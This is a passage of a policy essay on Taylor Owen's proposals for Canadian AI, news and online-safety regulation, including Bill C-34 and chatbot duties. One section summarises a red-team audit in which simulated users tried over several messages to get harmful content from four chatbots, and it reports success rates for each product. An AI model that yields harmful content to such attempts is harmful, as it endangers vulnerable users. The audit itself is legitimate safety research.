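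Bridgman and Owen then turned search on and asked questions about 140 articles that seven outlets had published in February 2026. They used each company's cheaper model: GPT-5-mini, Grok 4 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first two columns of figures are for ordinary questions about the topic.

| Model | Covered the article's distinctive reporting | Linked to a Canadian news site | Named the outlet when the question named it and asked for citations |
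|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54 percent | 29 percent | 86 percent |
| Grok | 59 percent | 45 percent | 74 percent |
| Claude | 72 percent | 66 percent | 97 percent |
| Gemini | 81 percent | 69 percent | 95 percent |

When users asked an ordinary question, the models named the original outlet in only 1 to 16 percent of responses. Paywalls made little difference, mostly because the models could find the same news elsewhere. They covered 64 percent of paywalled articles and 70 percent of free ones.

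The missing credit matters most when a model is wrong, because a reader with no source to check would have little reason to doubt the answer. OpenAI's cheaper model, for example, was asked about the Bank of Canada's June 2024 interest rate decision, which came after the model's training cutoff. It confidently answered that the bank had held rates steady, when the bank had cut them.

Bridgman and Owen slightly overstated their case by treating many of the responses as substitutes for the articles. Most of the coverage was partial summary. Close paraphrase made up about 8 percent of responses and verbatim copying less than 2 percent, and the researchers did not measure whether readers then skipped the article. They acknowledged that they could not tell whether models had learned the material from newspapers or from wire services or Wikipedia. Claude was both one of the models they tested and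 their main research tool, including for coding responses, though they checked the work.

The last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question already contained the outlet's name and a model could repeat it. Still, Bridgman and Owen are probably right that companies could make models name the publisher by default, since a model that links to an article has the publisher's address.

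When models credited a source, they mostly named a few large outlets. In the test without search, they named CBC News 238 times and the *Montreal Gazette* once. French-language outlets appeared in only 10 percent of responses about French stories. The researchers drew their stories from national outlets, so the study cannot show how local newspapers fare.

### What Owen concluded for journalism

In a policy brief, Owen and Bridgman (2026) argued that AI poses a different problem for publishers than social media did. Social media platforms took the advertising revenue associated with news, but readers still had to visit the publisher for the full story. AI companies deliver the substance of the story themselves.

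Owen had supported the Online News Act, but he and Bridgman did not think it could simply be extended to AI companies. The Act covers businesses that index and display news, and it puts a value on access to that news. Nobody has an equivalent way to value an article used to train a model. Copyright law was just as uncertain, because it permits unlicensed use only for listed purposes such as research, and no Canadian court had decided whether commercial AI training counts. A group of outlets is suing OpenAI in Ontario over the use of their news, Global News reported. The group includes The Globe and Mail, which distributes Owen's podcast.

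Owen and Bridgman also discussed a statutory license, under which AI companies could use journalism without asking but would have to pay a centrally set rate. This could help small publishers, who have little leverage in private negotiations. They did not choose among these options. They thought a rule requiring models to name their sources by default was the most achievable step, but admitted that it would not settle who pays.

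That caution seems wise after Meta's news block. An AI company asked to pay for news could drop Canadian outlets from its search results, though it could not easily remove what its models had already learned. Publishers want more than credit. In its response on governing AI, their trade association, News Media Canada (2025), said it agreed "wholeheartedly" with Owen and insisted that AI should not come at the expense of the people whose work it uses.

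### Solomon, growth and the most powerful models

Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025 and made adoption and growth his main priorities. He said regulation should be "light, tight, and right," because too much can drive away companies and capital. Owen also wanted adoption, but thought it depended on enforceable rules.

In Toronto Life's *Evan Solomon says Canada can't let Silicon Valley decide its future*, the minister argued that regulation and innovation need not conflict, citing pharmaceuticals and commercial aviation. Companies in those industries must get approval before they sell a drug or an airliner, whereas Owen asked only for risk assessments, audits and penalties. Solomon's comparison would therefore justify stricter rules than Owen proposed.

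They differ more clearly over who should be in charge. Solomon promotes AI and is also responsible for economic development in southern Ontario. Geist (2025) thought the new post looked like "an impossible job dressed up in ambition." Owen proposed giving enforcement to an independent commission, which would share data with the privacy commissioner and the Competition Bureau, and having a central office coordinate digital policy across departments.

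People who fear that early rules will slow innovation often point to the companies' expertise. A 2026 Postmedia column argued that AI developers understand their systems better than any regulator and should design the safeguards themselves. On the 2024 panel with Owen, Adrien Morisot of the Toronto developer Cohere gave an example of this expertise, describing how much judgment goes into filtering hate speech and misinformation out of training data. But a company that knows how to make a product safer may still earn more by not doing so, and Owen's audits would give a regulator some of the knowledge it lacks. His case is weaker on cost. Google can afford an audit far more easily than a small Canadian firm can, and he did not estimate what his measures would cost either of them.

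Others want governments to regulate the most powerful models directly. Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026) noted that the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, had helped renew Canada's debate over regulation. Karadeglija's *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies were calling for action on the risks AI poses to humans, despite President Trump's vehement opposition.

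Owen's plan is weakest on dangerous models that companies don't release. He cited the European Union's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but the bill he wanted to amend protected people who use a service. A company that kept a dangerous model for its own research would have no public users to protect, and so probably no duty under the amended act. A stand-alone law could cover that model, which is perhaps the best reason to take his concession about such a law seriously.

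### What the government's strategy took up

The government released its strategy, *AI for All*, on June 4, 2026. Its main targets were Solomon's. White reports in *Canada launches AI strategy to advance digital sovereignty, adoption* that the government wanted to raise AI adoption from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 and create more than 250,000 jobs.

The first of the six pillars in the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, and it follows Owen's reasoning closely. *Canada's AI for All Strategy* (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026) described trust as the strategy's foundation for confident adoption. The strategy promised a modernized privacy law and new online safety laws, the two routes Owen had recommended, and the government soon introduced a bill for each. It did not revive the Artificial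 Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, former justice minister David Lametti explained why Canada had given up comprehensive AI legislation for targeted laws.

The government heard from many people besides Owen and had drafted both kinds of law before he joined the Task Force, so his report probably did more to bring AI into those plans than to originate them. He got less on journalism. Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* reports that the word "copyright" does not appear in the 50-page strategy, although Solomon had promised the previous summer to address it.

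## AI chatbots and the Safe Social Media Act, 2026

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems repeatedly flagged one user's conversations with ChatGPT. Employees debated whether to tell Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet their threshold for telling police, and banned the account. Months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadians learned from a newspaper report in February 2026 what OpenAI had known.

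The following week, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged Evan Solomon and the culture minister, Marc Miller, to revive the online harms bill and extend it to chatbots. They also pointed to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which people had used in January to make sexualized images of women and children. Regulators in Europe and Asia investigated, but Canada had no regulator with the power to do so.

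Owen and Hayes did not want the main remedy after Tumbler Ridge to be the obvious one, requiring AI companies to report dangerous users to the police. Companies would have to monitor private conversations and hand them over on a scale that might violate the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of Canada's constitution. Reports would also come late, when someone is already close to violence. OpenAI had explained its own caution by saying that police who turn up unannounced at a young person's door can do harm. Owen and Hayes found this "not entirely unreasonable" but thought that one company should not settle the matter in private.

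### Could the framework have changed the outcome?

If Part 1 of Bill C-63 had covered chatbots and been fully in force in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to assess the risk that ChatGPT could contribute to violence, and publish a plan to reduce it. It would also have had to disclose how it flagged conversations, who reviewed them, when it called the police and how it handled cases in other countries. Stricter design rules would have applied if the user was a minor. An independent regulator could have penalized the company for failing to meet any of these requirements.

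None of these duties would have required OpenAI to send this user's conversations to the police. They might have let a regulator see OpenAI's threshold in advance. The regulator could then have pressed for a lower one, OpenAI might have called the police, and the police might have prevented the attack. That outcome depends on many steps, including a police report, which Owen and Hayes did not want to rely on. Their argument is strongest on the question of who should set the threshold. A chatbot that ended the conversation and directed the user to a counselor might also have helped, but nobody can know whether this user would have listened.

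Bill C-63 died in January 2025. Even if Parliament had instead passed a version that covered chatbots, a regulator created that winter would hardly have been ready by June. Owen later wrote that a working regulator might be two or three years away.

Owen and Hayes were more convincing when they said the government would have known more. Solomon had to summon OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to find out how their safety protocols worked. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a personal newsletter by arcanistzed, reports that OpenAI later told the government it was strengthening its criteria for contacting police. If so, outside scrutiny can change a company's threshold, and a regulator could apply that scrutiny before anyone dies.

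### Owen's advice on chatbots and the regulator

Owen sat on the federal expert panel on online safety, as he had in 2022. On June 8, two days before the government introduced its new bill, he published his own advice on how to amend Part 1 of Bill C-63. He thought the biggest gap in Part 1 was that it did not address chatbots.

Social media does harm mostly through distribution, when existing content reaches someone it shouldn't. A chatbot generates the content itself, in a private conversation that can feel intimate. Owen therefore wanted the same general duties for both, but different specific rules. A social media company would report what it removed, how fast, and how it tuned its recommendations. A chatbot company would report what it tested its model for before release, how often the model failed, and how the model responded when a conversation turned to suicide or violence. For children,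 the rules would cover autoplay and infinite scroll in feeds, and simulated romance and memory between sessions in chatbots.

Owen proposed to "regulate the harness, not the model," in response to the objection that rules like these will hold back a young, general-purpose technology. The model is the trained network, and the harness is what a company builds around it to make a product, such as filters, instructions and age checks. His proposed duties would apply to consumer products and a short list of serious harms, and would not cover research or model development. Canada can set such conditions for any product offered to Canadians, wherever the company trains the model.

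Ofcom, the British regulator, hired about 350 people for online safety, some from senior jobs at Meta, Microsoft and Google. Ordinary federal pay scales would not attract such people, so Owen wanted the Canadian regulator to hire outside them, perhaps as the Bank of Canada does. Approved researchers would get detailed platform data, as they can in the European Union. The regulator would get routine reports on when a company's systems flagged something and when the company decided not to act. The reports would not include the contents of private conversations.

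### A pause for under-16s

The government was also considering a ban on social media for children under 16. Owen had argued in January against a ban for under-14s, and in June he still called bans blunt, easy to get around and legally vulnerable. He instead proposed a pause that would require companies to keep under-16s off a platform until they proved it was safe for them. To prove this, companies would stop algorithms from pushing content into minors' accounts, turn off features that encourage compulsive use, and submit to independent audits.

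Unlike a permanent ban, a pause gives companies a reason to change their products. But Owen's pause would exclude more children than the under-14 ban he had opposed. If the regulator takes two or three years to start work, a child who is 13 when the pause begins could turn 16 before any platform has a chance to qualify.

Any age limit also depends on age assurance, a way of estimating or verifying users' ages. Owen conceded that there were no clean answers. He cited an Australian trial in which the best facial-estimation systems were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average and were less accurate for women and non-white users. He wanted Parliament to protect children's data before or alongside the new law, bar platforms from demanding photo ID, and separate the age check from the platform where possible. He was skeptical of broad exceptions for parental consent because he thought children could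 easily get around them and they would do the most harm to those in unsafe homes.

### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Owen wrote that Britain, the EU, Australia and Ireland had adopted the same basic design, so Canada did not need to invent one. He is broadly right about Britain and the EU, where large platforms must assess and reduce risks under a regulator's supervision. Australia fits less well, since its 2021 law relied mainly on removal orders and industry codes. Legislators also designed these laws mostly for platforms and search engines, so the laws offer less guidance on private conversations with a chatbot.

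Owen and Hayes overstated how far Canada was behind the rest of the G7. They called it the only G7 country with no digital safety regulator or online harms law. But the United States has no federal digital safety regulator either, and they acknowledged that federal platform regulation there had stalled.

The foreign evidence on age limits is discouraging. Owen noted that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks of Australia's ban, but that figure doesn't show how many children stayed off social media. Schuler reported in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that OpenMedia had cited studies in which 70 to 85 percent of Australians under 16 were still on it. In August 2026, France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law, partly because it gave parents no say. The ruling doesn't bind Canadian courts, but it is a problem for Owen's position on parental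 consent.

### What Bill C-34 requires

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10. It revived most of Part 1 of Bill C-63, left out the criminal and human rights provisions, and added chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* sets out the main duties.

Social media companies would have to reduce users' exposure to the same seven kinds of harmful content as in Bill C-63, with the same 24-hour deadline for blocking two of them. They would have to label deepfakes, and let users flag content and block other users. Unless exempted, some companies would also have to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The bill again excludes private messages.

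Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their products communicate harmful content, pose as a human or a licensed professional, encourage suicide or violence, or manipulate users into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from other people. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure themselves or someone else, the chatbot would have to stop at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. There is no minimum age for chatbot accounts.

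Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, thought these chatbot duties were reasonable but objected to the definition, which covers any system "capable" of simulating a sustained human relationship and so would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Owen's broader approach seems better on this point, because a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered the chatbot in the Tumbler Ridge case.

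| What Owen asked for | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Separate duties for chatbots | Separate duties, including crisis response |
| A pause that lifts when a platform meets an age-appropriate design code | A minimum age of 16, with exemptions for "adequate safeguards" that later rules would define |
| No photo-ID uploads, and age checks separate from the platform | Platforms responsible for age checks, with methods left to later rules |
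| A standalone regulator | A Digital Safety Commission |
| Data for approved researchers | Researcher access to data |
| Reports on when companies flag a case and decide not to act | Public criteria for telling police, and the number of times a company did so |

In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the requirement in the last row would have made OpenAI publish its criteria for reporting to police, but a count of its reports would not have included one it decided against making. The bill does not require companies to report to police, though the Commission would issue guidelines on such reports, and whether to require them would be reconsidered in a review after five years.

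The Commission could fine a company up to 3 percent of its global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. For offenses, the maximum is 5 percent or $20 million. Geist noted that these percentages were well below those in Bill C-63 and suspected that the government wanted to avoid another trade fight with the United States. In a CBC interview, which McGill summarized in *Taylor Owen on Enforcing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Owen cited the 3 percent penalty and the British and European rules as evidence that Canada could enforce the law against American companies.

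### An audit of four chatbots

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) gathered evidence on whether chatbots needed such rules. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in English and French in May and June 2026. The tests covered six of the bill's seven categories of harmful content, leaving out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. In each of 420 tests, a simulated user tried over several messages to obtain harmful content. The attempt fully succeeded in 145 tests (35 percent).

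Where they could, they tested both the consumer app and the developer system, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. Meta had no public developer system at the time.

| Product | Success rate, developer system | Success rate, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62 percent | 67 percent |
| ChatGPT | 62 percent | 38 percent |
| Claude | 2 percent | about 7 percent |
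| Meta AI | not tested | 5 percent |

(The figure for Claude's app is an inference. If each of the seven systems had 60 tests, the other six account for all but about four of the 145 successes.)

"One in three" is the average across all seven systems, while "62 percent" is the rate for two developer systems. *Some AI chatbots are much better at blocking harmful content than others* (Osman, 2026) opened with the 62 percent figure for both Gemini and ChatGPT, although people who use ChatGPT's app had better protection than that figure suggests. Every test was a deliberate attempt to get around the safeguards, so neither number is the chance that an ordinary conversation turns harmful. Google replied that the Gemini app has an extensive system of safeguards.

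Claude and Meta AI resisted nearly every attempt, so the failures of Gemini's app and ChatGPT's developer system were avoidable. On child self-harm, those two products each produced usable content in two of six attempts. Steel and colleagues noted in a companion memo that none of the four products checked a user's age.

The results support "regulate the harness" only in part. Meta's protection came from a filter around its model, but Claude's came mostly from the model itself. Steel and colleagues thought regulating the finished product was probably right but "cannot be the whole answer." A company can meet a duty on its product by using a safer model, so the slogan is still useful as a rule about who owes the duty. It is less useful for small apps built on a permissive developer system, because those apps might have too few users for the bill to cover them.

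The audit has other limits. ChatGPT's app mostly ran a smaller model than the one the researchers tested through the developer system, so they could not tell whether the app's filters made it safer. One Gemini update left the overall rate about the same but made some harms more likely and others less, which suggests such results go out of date quickly. The tests also did not cover the manipulation and false intimacy that had worried Owen in January. The researchers did not count refusals of reasonable requests, because they expected overcautious products to lose out to competitors. Heavy fines could weaken that competitive pressure, so a regulator should measure both harmful responses and unnecessary refusals.

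### A ban first, exemptions later

Supporters of the age limit told the House of Commons heritage committee that it was a pause, not a ban. Geist (2026) replied on December 1, in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, that "this product stays on the market" while everyone has to prove their age to use it. A face scan cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, so many young adults would have to show ID as well. By his count, the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. He wanted Parliament to drop the ban, write safety standards into the law, and restrict young people's access only to platforms that don't meet those standards.

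Geist and Owen still agree on using access to young users as leverage over companies. Owen would pause a company's access to those users until it proves its product safe, whereas Geist would remove access only if the company fails on safety. Owen's approach creates the stronger incentive, but only if a regulator exists to end the pause. During the October debate, a Conservative MP cited government estimates that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating, as Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*.

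Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, proposed delaying the age limit until the Commission can review platforms' safety plans. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that she would also require those plans to address addictive design and recommendation systems. Her proposal seems the best of those made because it keeps Owen's incentive and spares people age checks on platforms that would soon be exempt.

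The number of people who would have to show ID is uncertain. MediaPolicy.ca expects most adults to avoid a face scan, but only because platforms would analyze their search and posting history to approve them. The government has departed from Owen's advice to separate age checks from platforms where possible. Miller told The Logic that platforms should initially be responsible for the checks, though Ottawa was exploring an optional system of its own.

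### Free expression and the Commission's power

Conservative MPs criticized the bill's definition of hateful content and wanted to limit it to "intense and extreme" speech, as in criminal law. The bill would not require companies to remove hate speech, only to reduce users' exposure to it. At committee, Owen asked the Conservatives, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?"

The question is a good one to ask about recommendations, because a person can be free to speak without having a right to be promoted by a company's software. But it does not address the old worry that large fines would encourage hasty removal of lawful posts. It also does not help with the age limit, which would stop a 15-year-old from having an account.

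OpenMedia's executive director, Matt Hatfield, suggested a remedy in his testimony on November 17. According to Schuler, he wanted companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression, and the Commission to give written reasons when it reviews their plans. He also warned that the Commission would have less structural independence than the Privacy Commissioner, and wanted MPs from all parties to vet its members. Owen should welcome the vetting amendment, since his case depends on an independent regulator. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026) objected more generally to the Commission's "broad, undefined powers," but accepted age checks for pornography sites.

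Miller said on December 1 that he was open to "reasonable" amendments, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Government open to amending digital safety bill*. By December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller will largely decide which amendments succeed. The bill must then pass the House and the Senate. After that, cabinet has to appoint the Commission, which must publish its draft regulations for public comment, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Torys.
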